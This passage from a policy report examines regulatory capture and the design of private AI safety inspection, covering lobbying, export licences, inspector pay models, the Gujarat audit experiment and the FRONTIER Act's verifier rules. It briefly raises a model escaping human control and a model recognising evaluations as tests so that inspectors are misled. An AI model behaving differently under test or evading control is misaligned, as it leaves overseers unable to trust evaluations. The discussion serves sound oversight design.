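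Stigler tested the theory by comparing rules with the interests of the groups they affected. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-distance freight from the railroads. The limits were more generous where farmers owned many trucks, where railroads mostly carried long-distance freight and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better. These three factors explained about half of the variation between states for four-wheeled trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheeled ones. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Damage to roads does not easily explain that rule. The statistical pattern is weaker evidence, because a state with good roads had a public reason to allow heavier trucks. A rule can also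 benefit an industry that did nothing to bring it about.

### Paying an agency to keep quiet

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) examines collusion between a company and the agency that supervises it. Suppose Congress decides what an electricity company may charge, and the agency discovers that the company's costs are low. If the agency tells Congress, Congress will lower the price. The company would gain by giving officials cash or promising them jobs in return for their silence.

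The value of that silence depends on the pricing scheme. A hidden cost advantage is worth a lot if the company keeps every dollar by which its costs fall short of a fixed price, and almost nothing if Congress refunds its costs. A legislature that fears collusion should therefore give the company weaker incentives, which makes silence worth less, and accept that the company will try less hard to cut costs.

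The same trade-off applies to rewards for safer developers. In the earlier example, cutting a 30-day review to ten days was worth about $258 million to a developer. An official who knew of a monitoring failure that should disqualify the developer from the shorter review could save it that much by saying nothing. If the review were only five days shorter, her silence would be worth about $65 million, but the developer would also have less reason to improve its monitoring.

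Secret deals leave few records, so economists look for their side effects, as Leaver did in her study of utility commissions. She found a link between officials' terms in office and price reviews, which is evidence against bribery as the main explanation there.

### Jobs with the companies

Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether inventions deserve patents, and many later join the law firms that file applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to those examiners' later employers. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points in the grant rate, when 63% of all applications succeeded.

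Several findings make it unlikely that examiners simply respected firms that filed good applications and then went to work for them. The patent office assigns applications within each specialty more or less at random, so examiners couldn't pick easy cases from a favoured firm. Examiners were also more lenient towards other firms in the same ZIP code as their later employer, where they might have hoped to find work. The leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring. Patents that examiners granted to their later employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from other patents, which suggests that the inventions were weaker.

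Studies of other agencies provide evidence against capture. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that earlier research on American bank examiners tended not to find it, and that law firms defending companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) hired the agency's harsher lawyers. According to Chicago Booth, former SEC staff filed 789 notices in five years that they intended to represent outside companies before the agency, but nobody had proved that any of them had done favours in return for a job.

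Employers may want to hire officials who have been lenient with them or officials who have shown skill, which a tough record can demonstrate. Leniency was easy for patent examiners because their supervisors mostly approved their decisions without checking them. Examiners earning $75,000 to $104,000 a year could move to a law firm for up to about $160,000. AI developers can offer a much larger raise, so officials at an AI agency would be more tempted to be lenient in the hope of a job.

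Even a modest bias could substantially reduce the benefit of licensing. Suppose that in the licensing example, officials who hoped for jobs in the industry licensed one in ten of the models that failed the test. The public would gain about 10 units from the safe models among them and lose 160 from the dangerous ones. The net gain from licensing would fall by nearly a third, from 482 to about 332.

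### Thinking like the industry

Officials can favour companies without wanting anything in return. They may have the same training as the developers' engineers, be friends with some of them and share their view of which dangers are serious. Scholars call this cultural capture, and it is the hardest kind of capture to detect because the shared view may be correct.

Researchers could study officials who will never work in the industry, such as those about to retire. If these officials also become more lenient the longer they deal with a company, hopes of a job can't be the reason. Rotating on-site inspectors would provide another test, since a newcomer might object to things her predecessor had stopped noticing.

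### Early evidence from AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts, mostly in the United States, in January and February 2024. Experts in 15 interviews said that companies influenced which problems officials paid attention to. Direct lobbying came up in 13, influence through academics in ten, and the withholding or selective release of information in nine. The experts disagreed about whether job moves between government and industry already mattered, though some expected them to matter once there were rules to enforce. No one suggested that officials identified with the AI industry, but experts in seven interviews worried about officials deferring to technical expertise and famous executives.

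Most of the experts Wei and colleagues consulted did not think the industry had captured American AI policy. The researchers chose them partly for convenience and included nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The experts' answers are therefore informed suspicions, and they gave them when there was hardly any AI regulator for the industry to capture.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found 249 cases that matched known patterns of corporate capture in 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. Claims that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common. But such claims are sometimes true, as the burden of a 90-day review in the licensing example suggests, so counting them can't show that companies led officials to a bad decision.

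A company might also overwhelm an agency with technical material that nobody else can check. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, civil society groups and governments cited more research and law. Public comments alone therefore don't appear to give companies control over what officials know. The study doesn't cover private meetings, where a company may say much more.

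Spending on those meetings has risen quickly. Lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). By the third quarter, those figures had risen to $2.11 million and $1.53 million, and Nvidia spent $2.15 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Nvidia's figure isn't strictly comparable because the company uses a different accounting method.

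These sums are tiny for the companies. At the revenue Anthropic reported in May, it would earn its third-quarter lobbying budget in about 24 minutes. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that the spending does not show that anyone changed a decision. Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* reports that AI companies had already tried and failed to persuade Congress to bar states from regulating AI.

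The evidence on job moves consists of individual cases. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have helped the company. People also move from industry into government, as the UK institute's chief scientist did. A test like the patent study would need many decisions by officials with the power to refuse, and the British and American institutes don't have that power. A future agency could make such a test possible by recording who reviewed each model and where those people later worked.

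### Rules as a barrier to rivals

Critics suspect that large developers who ask for regulation want to burden smaller competitors. Vice President JD Vance said in September 2026 that he was uneasy about frontier companies asking for rules, according to the opinion newsletter Amuse on X. The suspicion fits Stigler's claim that industries seek to control entry. Sam Peltzman has pointed out that large drug companies and banks can bear the fixed costs of safety rules much more easily than small ones, according to Conversable Economist (2022).

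However, most laws and bills on frontier AI exempt small companies. California's strictest duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Suppose a rule with the same cutoff costs each covered developer $20 million a year to comply with.

| Developer's yearly revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $400 million | None; the developer is exempt |
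| $600 million | 3.3% |
| $5 billion | 0.4% |
| $47 billion | 0.04% |

The rule exempts the smallest developers, so it gives the largest ones no advantage over them. It does the most harm to a developer that has just outgrown the exemption, which may be the largest developers' most dangerous rival. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by adding a higher tier. According to the newsletter Amuse on X, only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire licensed verifiers. The newsletter still warns that long waits for a handful of verifiers could hold up a growing company.

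Stigler's own evidence suggests that lawmakers often favour small firms. When the US government limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest only 3.8%. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It predicts that schools, hospitals, lawyers and media companies will also put pressure on an AI regulator, since AI threatens their business.

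Other critics fear that the industry supports regulation to weaken it. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed effects on competition. One expert thought large companies might want the law to require what they already do, which would spare them new costs while competitors had to catch up. Such a law would bear out the fears of both groups of critics, because it would change little at the large companies and put their competitors at a disadvantage.

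The changes companies request help distinguish the two motives. A company that wants a barrier to competitors should favour low size thresholds and expensive paperwork, while one that wants weak rules should favour high thresholds and narrow duties. One of the experts said that companies pushed for a higher compute threshold and a broad exemption for open-source models during the negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's draft bill exempts small companies and requires the government to persuade a judge before blocking a model. Both examples look more like attempts to limit the rules than to exclude competitors, although a company may sincerely believe that narrower rules are better.

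A federal law that overrides state laws could also weaken regulation while appearing to add to it. Lau and colleagues report that under Representative Trahan's reworked FRONTIER Act, federal rules would override only less strict state laws. Developers who want to escape California's rules would then have little reason to support the bill.

### Licences for chip exports to China

The Commerce Department decides which advanced AI chips American companies may sell to China. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia, the Trump administration agreed to let it sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. A rule in January 2026 replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. It also gave the US government 25% of the revenue, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

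On 19 November a House committee released the confidential licensing records. They showed that by May the department had approved more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips for which Nvidia and AMD had requested licences, Goel reports in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. Tencent received permission to buy 150,000, although the Pentagon had put it on a list of Chinese military companies in January 2025. The department approved purchases by Alibaba, Baidu and BYD before the Pentagon added them to the list in June, Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

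Dhar reports in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* that officials in the administration and Congress have accused the Commerce Department of being too close to Nvidia. The New York Times reported that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore, for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. Any suggestion that Nvidia improperly influenced the case is an allegation. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure in the case and follows national security regulations closely when it grants licences. It also says the January rule imposes significant extra requirements on applicants. Nvidia says the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

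The approval figures alone can't show whether the licensing office favoured Nvidia. The office approved only about a quarter of the chips. Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted, which matches the per-customer limit that sources described in Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). But every application stated that there was little risk of the chips being diverted, so officials needed their own information to check this.

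The White House made the most important decision, to allow the sales, before any application reached the licensing office. Even an officer with no interest in pleasing Nvidia then had to work under the new policy. The government also gained a financial interest in approving licences. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in revenue from H200 sales to China for the three months ending in October. The government's quarter share of that would be $600 million, or 60 times CAISI's yearly budget. A statute for an AI agency should fix the standard for approval, so that companies can't get a weaker one by lobbying the president, and should not give the government a share of the sales.

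### Making capture harder

A cooling-off period stops officials from joining a company they regulated until some time has passed. Suppose a job at a developer pays an official $1 million a year more than the agency for five years. A one-year ban removes only a fifth of that extra pay, and it may put off good candidates who have no intention of doing favours. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that their results don't justify such bans, because the prospect of a private job may attract able people to the agency and make them work harder.

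An agency could instead take officials off a developer's cases once they start discussing a job there. But the patent examiners were lenient toward firms that merely might have hired them, and an AI official could see every frontier developer as a possible employer. A second reviewer for each decision would address the problem more directly, because a lenient official would have to convince a colleague. The patent office could hardly afford this for a million applications, but an agency that reviews a few dozen models a year could. (Private verifiers need their own rules on conflicts of interest, which a later section covers.)

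Publishing the reasons for a decision helps outsiders spot favours. The agency should explain approvals as well as refusals, since a refused developer will complain anyway but a generous approval may go unquestioned. But written reasons can be a formality. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the rule. Its author argued that agencies discuss comments partly to defend their decisions in court.

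Ayres and Braithwaite, who devised the pyramid of sanctions, wanted a public-interest group to see everything the regulator sees, join its negotiations with the company and have the same right as the regulator to go to court if the regulator failed to act. To stop companies from capturing the group too, they wanted other groups to be able to compete for its place. This would give the scattered public in Stigler's theory a representative with the time and information to object. Full access is harder to grant for AI, because internal records may reveal trade secrets or ways to misuse a model. A few cleared experts could see the sensitive material on the agency's premises, provided they don't depend on developers for money or computing power.

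A second agency can also make it harder to hide a problem. If two agencies each have a 20% chance of keeping quiet about a serious failure, and they decide independently, the chance that both keep quiet is 4%. But if both can refuse a licence and each wrongly refuses 10% of safe models, together they wrongly refuse up to 19% of them. It would be better to let one agency decide and give the other the power to inspect the same records and publish what it finds, as the House committee did with the chip licences. Developers, like banks, should not be able to choose which agency regulates them.

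## How the pay of private inspectors shapes what they report

One of the best-known proposals for AI regulation would let developers choose among private regulators licensed by the government. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, first described the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Developers would pay the regulators they choose, so the proposal depends on whether those regulators will report findings that the developers don't like.

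### A market for regulation

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) argues that government agencies can't turn a goal such as "no help with bioweapons" into technical requirements as fast as AI changes. Industry standards bodies perhaps can, but voters have no say over how much risk those bodies accept on the public's behalf. The paper therefore proposes that the government set the outcome and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best way of reaching it. Every developer would have to hire one. A private regulator could write rules, monitor its customers and, with the government's authority, fine them. The government would check the regulator's results and could suspend or revoke its licence.

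For biological weapons, the government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. An official group of experts would license a company only if its approval of a model justified high confidence that the model couldn't help terrorists make certain toxins. The experts wouldn't prescribe the tests, but they would keep evaluating the companies' work and could add specific measurements as they learned more.

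Hadfield and Clark hope this would draw investors and engineers into inventing better tests, which they think a public agency is badly placed to do. It could also help developers operating in many countries. Each government would license the inspectors it trusted, and a developer could pick one licensed by several governments, without those governments having to agree on a common rule.

Hadfield and Clark say inspectors would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because an inspector that fell short of the required outcome would lose its licence. That works where the government can see the outcome. If an inspector approved unsafe self-driving cars, the accidents would soon show up in the figures. But even a careless frontier developer will probably go ten years without a catastrophe, so a lenient inspector could keep its licence for just as long.

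Meanwhile the lenient inspector would win customers. Suppose a strict inspector takes ten days longer to approve a model that earns its developer $12.9 million a day, as in the earlier examples. The delay would cost the developer $129 million, so it would prefer the lenient inspector even if that inspector charged $100 million more. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls letting developers choose and pay their inspectors a key design flaw of the proposal. Versions of the proposal appear in several American bills and a Connecticut law (see the next section).

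Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that inspectors might help their customers cheat. They say the government must therefore watch the inspectors closely, which should be easier with five or ten inspectors than with, for example, 1,000 companies. It wouldn't be easier in frontier AI, because there would be about as many inspectors as developers. Hadfield and Clark also accept that two or three developers could hardly support a competitive market for inspectors.

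### A race between two developers

The government could try to make it profitable for inspectors to be strict. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to compare two ways of doing so. The model starts with two developers racing to build a new AI capability. Winning is worth 100 units per period to a developer that works at normal speed. Safety precautions cost 1 unit per period. A developer that skips them works *s* times as fast, so it beats a careful rival and collects the prize sooner, but it runs a risk *r* of a disaster that destroys its gain. If both developers make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning.

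In the paper's main example, skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and carries a 60% risk of disaster. Without an inspector, a developer can expect the following gains per period.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 49 | −1 |
| Developer is reckless | 60 | 30 |

Each developer earns more by being reckless, whatever the other does. But two reckless developers get 30 each, while two careful ones would get 49.

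This conflict arises only for some combinations of speed and risk. Leaving out the small cost of precautions, two careful developers expect 50 each and two reckless ones expect 50 × (1 − *r*) × *s*. They are therefore better off both being careful if (1 − *r*) × *s* is below 1. But the developers in the model gradually copy whatever has worked for others, and they settle on caution only if it does better against a rival who is equally likely to be careful or reckless. For that, (1 − *r*) × *s* has to be below 1/3. Between these limits lies what the paper calls the dilemma zone:

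1/3 < (1 − *r*) × *s* < 1

(The preprint prints the two conditions for safety the other way round, which contradicts its own payoffs.)

| Speed advantage of reckless work | Risks of disaster in the dilemma zone |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 33% to 78% |
| 2 times | 50% to 83% |
| 4 times | 75% to 92% |

When the risk of disaster is above the zone, developers are careful out of self-interest, and when it is below, recklessness benefits society in the model because the new technology arrives sooner. If recklessness makes development four times as fast, even a 50% risk of disaster falls below the zone. Bova and colleagues use roughly these figures to illustrate large language models, and conclude that a regulatory market would mainly hold back useful work.

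That conclusion depends on the basic model's assumption that a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it, but the attack on Hugging Face hurt someone else. When the model includes harm to outsiders worth, for example, 20% of the benefit of getting the technology as soon as possible, regulatory markets do much better. Once that harm is large enough, excessive regulation is no longer an important concern. The model is therefore more useful for comparing ways of paying inspectors than for deciding how much risk to allow.

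### Bounties and vigilant pay

In the full model, an inspector first decides whether to spend 1 unit on good tools and staff. If it does, it has a 60% chance of catching a reckless developer; otherwise it catches nobody. Developers can see what the inspector chose before they decide how to behave. A developer caught being reckless has to continue at half the speed of a careful one.

A good inspector makes being careful the best choice for each developer, whatever its rival does, but only while the inspector stays good. Against a careful rival, a careful developer earns 49 and a reckless one about 44. Against a reckless rival, a careful developer earns 39 and a reckless one about 19.

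The government can't tell directly which inspectors have invested in good tools, so it has to base their pay on results. It could pay inspectors a bounty for catching reckless developers. Or it could pay every inspector and take the money back from any that let a reckless developer through. Bova and colleagues call the second method a vigilant incentive. With payments of 1.2 units, inspectors earn the following after the cost of good tools.

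| How developers behave | Bounty, good inspector | Bounty, poor inspector | Vigilant pay, good inspector | Vigilant pay, poor inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always reckless | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Careful only under a good inspector | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most, because it describes how a developer in the dilemma zone should behave. Under a bounty, an inspector that invests makes the developers careful, so it has nobody to catch and loses the cost of its tools. It does better not to invest, and the developers go back to being reckless. A larger bounty doesn't help, because it still pays nothing for preventing violations, which is the inspector's main benefit to the public. At 2 units, a good inspector would profit if developers were always reckless, but it would still lose 1 unit once they behaved.

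Vigilant pay rewards an inspector for keeping developers careful. In the last row, a good inspector keeps its 1.2 units and makes a profit of 0.2, while a poor one has to pay the money back. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being good, which is 1 unit here. If poor inspectors also catch some violations, they sometimes keep their pay, so the payment must be larger. If they caught half of reckless developers, it would have to exceed 1.33 units.

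Even so, not every inspector invests. When developers have been careful for a long time, a poor inspector earns 1.2 units and a good one only 0.2, so inspectors become complacent and some developers turn reckless again. When developers are reckless whatever the inspector does, a good inspector keeps its pay only if it catches both developers, which has a 36% chance. It therefore loses 0.57 units on average and stops investing. A payment above 2.8 units would keep it investing, but would also fund strict inspection in cases where, according to the model, developers should be free to race.

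The paper gives two further arguments against bounties. An inspector might exaggerate or invent violations to collect one, and developers' safety staff might stop cooperating with someone who profits from their mistakes. A government can also create a bounty by accident if inspectors win work mainly by becoming known for catching violations, because an inspector whose customers follow the rules can't build that reputation.

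### What vigilant pay requires

The government can take back an inspector's pay only if it learns about the violation the inspector missed. Bova and colleagues assume that it always does. Suppose instead that misses come to light with probability *d*, and let *g* be the payment. A poor inspector then keeps *g* × (1 − *d*) on average, while a good one earns *g* − 1. Investing pays only if

*g* × *d* > 1

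If the government paid inspectors 1.2 units, it would have to discover more than 83% of their misses. If it discovered only 20%, it would have to pay them more than 5 units, five times the cost of good inspection. It could also fine inspectors for what they missed, but a small research group may not be able to pay.

Inspectors of AI developers could miss violations that stay hidden for a long time, as the Medicare portal breach did. To find such violations without the developer's help, a government needs its own access to logs and people who can interpret them. The paper accepts that private inspectors can't replace this ability, so even with a regulatory market, the government still faces the difficulty of hiring experts.

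The model also leaves out the main weakness of the original proposal, because it pairs developers with an inspector instead of letting them look for a lenient one. It doesn't include bribes either. Bova and colleagues expect developers to pay more for inspectors they think will judge them favourably. Vigilant pay would also have to outweigh this extra money.

The model's comparison favours private inspectors over a public agency with the same detection rate. The agency would deter all recklessness in the dilemma zone, but it would also punish developers below the zone, where racing is the better outcome in the model. Private inspectors stop investing there because they can't earn their pay. This advantage is debatable, because the model assumes the agency inspects just as strictly however low the risk is, and a real agency could relax its inspections.

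AI Frontiers proposes replacing hired inspectors with compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that misjudged a developer would lose its own money as soon as a victim claimed, so nobody would have to look for the mistake. But this works only for accidents that lead to claims, and insurers have the same trouble finding out what happens inside a company. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed the checks that would have let insurers make customers safer rather than just charge them for the risk.

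### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what would happen if plants neither chose nor paid their auditors.

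Under the old system, plants paid about $480 for an audit that cost roughly $800 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements. The researchers sent independent engineers to measure again. For particles in smoke, auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, and 73% as just below it. The engineers found 59% of plants above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

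The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. Roughly half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors from a common pool at a fixed rate, averaging about $900 per audit, which covered the cost of the work.
- Engineers repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
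- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so better auditors can't explain the drop. Some false reporting remained under the new system. Auditors placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' measurements.

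Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Limiting the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11, because a few very dirty plants raise the average under the old system.

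The dirtiest plants probably reacted most because Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten, so an honest audit could seriously hurt a polluter's business. Better reporting alone would probably change a developer's behavior less where the largest fine is a small fraction of what the developer gains from a violation, as with some of the American fines discussed earlier.

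Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each contributed. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution then rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the earlier trend, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, although the researchers didn't randomize its timing. They also argue that the changes reinforce each other. For example, if auditors weren't randomly assigned to plants, a plant could still seek out an auditor known for leniency, even if auditors were paid from a pool.

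The new system resembles vigilant pay more than a bounty, because auditors received a fee whether or not they found a violation, and less if a second measurement showed they had been inaccurate. It worked even though engineers repeated only a fifth of the readings, probably because each auditor took many readings. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has a 20% chance of being repeated, there is an 89% chance that at least one will be checked.

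### Who pays the rating agencies

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. American agencies once made their money by selling ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and Standard & Poor's did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012). When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose to about the same level.

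Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of credit ratings with similar findings. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied complex bundles of debt rated by a single agency. The team that monitored existing ratings made more accurate judgments than the more commercially minded team that issued them, and a gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

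Some of the difference between agencies could arise because an agency gives a better rating to a company it knows better, not because it wants the fee. But Griffin and Tang found that the more generous judgments were less accurate, which fits poorly with that explanation. Rating agencies also care about their reputations, but this evidently didn't remove the bias. AI inspectors would have even less reason to worry about their reputations, because borrowers default often enough for investors to notice bad ratings, while AI catastrophes are very rare.

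### Checking an AI inspector's work

An AI agency could copy the first two changes from Gujarat fairly easily by assigning inspectors itself and paying them from an industry levy. Six inspectors at $1 million a year each would cost less than half a day's income from the model in the earlier examples. The assignment couldn't be completely random, since few groups have the necessary skills and some have business ties to a developer. But the agency could exclude groups with conflicts of interest, choose randomly from the rest, and give more work to inspectors who had proved accurate. This would preserve some of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want without letting developers choose their inspectors.

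An AI inspector's findings are harder to check by repeating the measurements than a pollution inspector's. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get about the same result. But if an inspector concludes that a model wouldn't try to escape human control, no instrument can show whether that is true, and a second inspector might agree only because the model recognised both tests as tests. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* warns that audits can create false confidence and that tests of a model's behaviour can't guarantee safety.

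Some parts of an AI inspection do have a right answer. A second team can check whether a sandbox was really isolated, whether the developer ran the tests it promised, and whether the logs contain break-ins the first team missed. The agency can also create right answers by planting faults, so it doesn't have to wait for a disaster to learn which inspectors are good. Suppose it hides 20 fake break-ins among real agent logs, with the developer's help, and that a good inspector finds 60% of such faults while a poor one finds 10%. If the agency requires inspectors to find at least seven, it will fail a good inspector or pass a poor one less than 1% of the time.

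Planted faults test inspectors only on dangers the agency has already thought of, and inspectors may learn to look for little else. Holmström and Milgrom's warning about rewarding only measurable work applies to inspectors as well as developers. The agency should therefore keep accuracy bonuses small compared with the fixed fee, and use failed checks mainly to decide who gets the next assignment. For judgments that nobody can check, it would have to read the inspector's reasoning and ask another expert to look for mistakes in it.

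## Licensed private verifiers in American law and bills

A verifier is a private body that the government licenses or credentials to judge a developer's safety. The statutes call it an "independent verification organization". The FRONTIER Act, the most detailed American bill on AI verifiers, lets developers choose their verifier and relies on a licence to keep it honest, whereas the Gujarat experiment took the choice of auditor away from the factories. Illinois and California have passed milder laws on outside checks, and California is considering a stricter one.

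| Text | Outside check | When it starts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Yearly audit for large developers, plus continuous assessment by a licensed verifier for the largest | Audit: a year after enactment. Verifier: a year after the first one with room for a client gets its licence | Bill before the House, under revision |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit | 2028 | Law |
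| California SB 813 | Voluntary audit by a verifier with a state credential | State criteria due by 1 May 2027 | Law |
| California AB 1405 | No duty to have an audit, but auditors must register | 1 January 2029 | Law |
| California's November report | Compulsory assessment by licensed verifiers | No date | Recommendation |

### One developer's path through the FRONTIER Act

The text introduced in the US House of Representatives sorts frontier developers by size. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department every year, and hire an outside auditor to check whether it follows the framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period, must also hire a licensed verifier.

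The verifier has a harder job than the auditor because it must judge whether the framework and the developer's precautions are good enough. This addresses a weakness of California's SB 53, under which a company can reduce its risk of a violation by promising less.

Suppose Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027. Commerce would have until the end of June to write the licensing rules. To get a licence, a verifier would then submit a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep its methods up to date, and Commerce would have to find every part adequate. The developer's duty to hire a verifier would begin a year after Commerce licensed the first one "with capacity to accept an engagement", so it would never begin if nobody qualified. If Commerce licensed that verifier at the end of 2027, the developer could wait until the end of 2028 to hire one, and the first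 report might not arrive until mid-2029.

Once hired, the verifier can ask for unredacted records, systems and staff interviews, including those about internal use. The developer may impose narrowly tailored security rules, but the verifier must describe any serious limit on its access in its report. OpenAI can now refuse its evaluators' requests without breaking any law, whereas under the bill a refusal could cost it up to $1 million a day.

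The verifier decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months. Each report starts a fixed timetable.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The verifier sends its report to the developer and the Commerce Department simultaneously |
| Day 14 | The developer tells the verifier in writing what it has done, or will do, about the recommended corrections |
| 7 days after that | The verifier gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate |
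| Day 30 | The developer sends Commerce a response that includes the opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report |

The developer and officials get the report at the same time, so the developer can't bargain over the final text before officials see it. But the bill doesn't stop a verifier from showing its client a draft.

AI models can change a lot in six months, so the bill also provides for reports in between. A verifier must report within seven days if it decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, and must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials can order an extra assessment at any time. The developer itself must report any loss of control over a frontier model within 72 hours, even if nobody has been hurt. The Hugging Face attack would presumably have counted, although California's narrower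 definition probably left it out.

The cycle is weakest after a bad report. The developer must describe its plans for the recommended corrections, but section 5 doesn't expressly require it to carry them out or list failure to fix a fault as a punishable violation. Commerce might close this gap, since the bill tells it to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Otherwise, a developer could reply to the report on time, publish the summary and continue without fixing the faults, unless the danger was imminent enough for an emergency order.

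### Weighing a model's benefits against a catastrophe

The bill defines a risk as acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh it. It doesn't require a developer to eliminate the risk of catastrophe or keep it below a fixed probability. Its threshold for a catastrophe, in casualties or damage, is the same as in Anthropic's draft bill.

Suppose a model will bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. Suppose also that a $100 million safeguard would halve the chance of disaster. It would prevent $5 billion in expected harm, 50 times its cost, but the model passes without it. The verifier's report needs to list only the corrections "necessary to achieve" an acceptable level, and this model has already achieved it. The definition compares releasing the model with not releasing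 it, but it is often more useful to compare releasing it with and without one more safeguard.

This definition allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. If the benefits were $500 billion, the model would pass even with an almost 50% chance of the same disaster. The definition also doesn't distinguish between those who benefit and those who are harmed, though they may be different people.

The definition usefully makes verifiers count what the public loses when a safe model stays off the market, which a cautious official might ignore. But the result depends on a probability nobody can measure. If one honest verifier puts the chance of disaster at 1% and another at 10%, the $50 billion model passes with the first and fails with the second. A developer that can choose between them will choose the first. Verifiers also have to estimate the benefits, and people who are good at testing models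 for dangerous abilities aren't necessarily good at economic forecasting. Much of their information about the benefits would come from the developer.

### How a verifier can lose its licence

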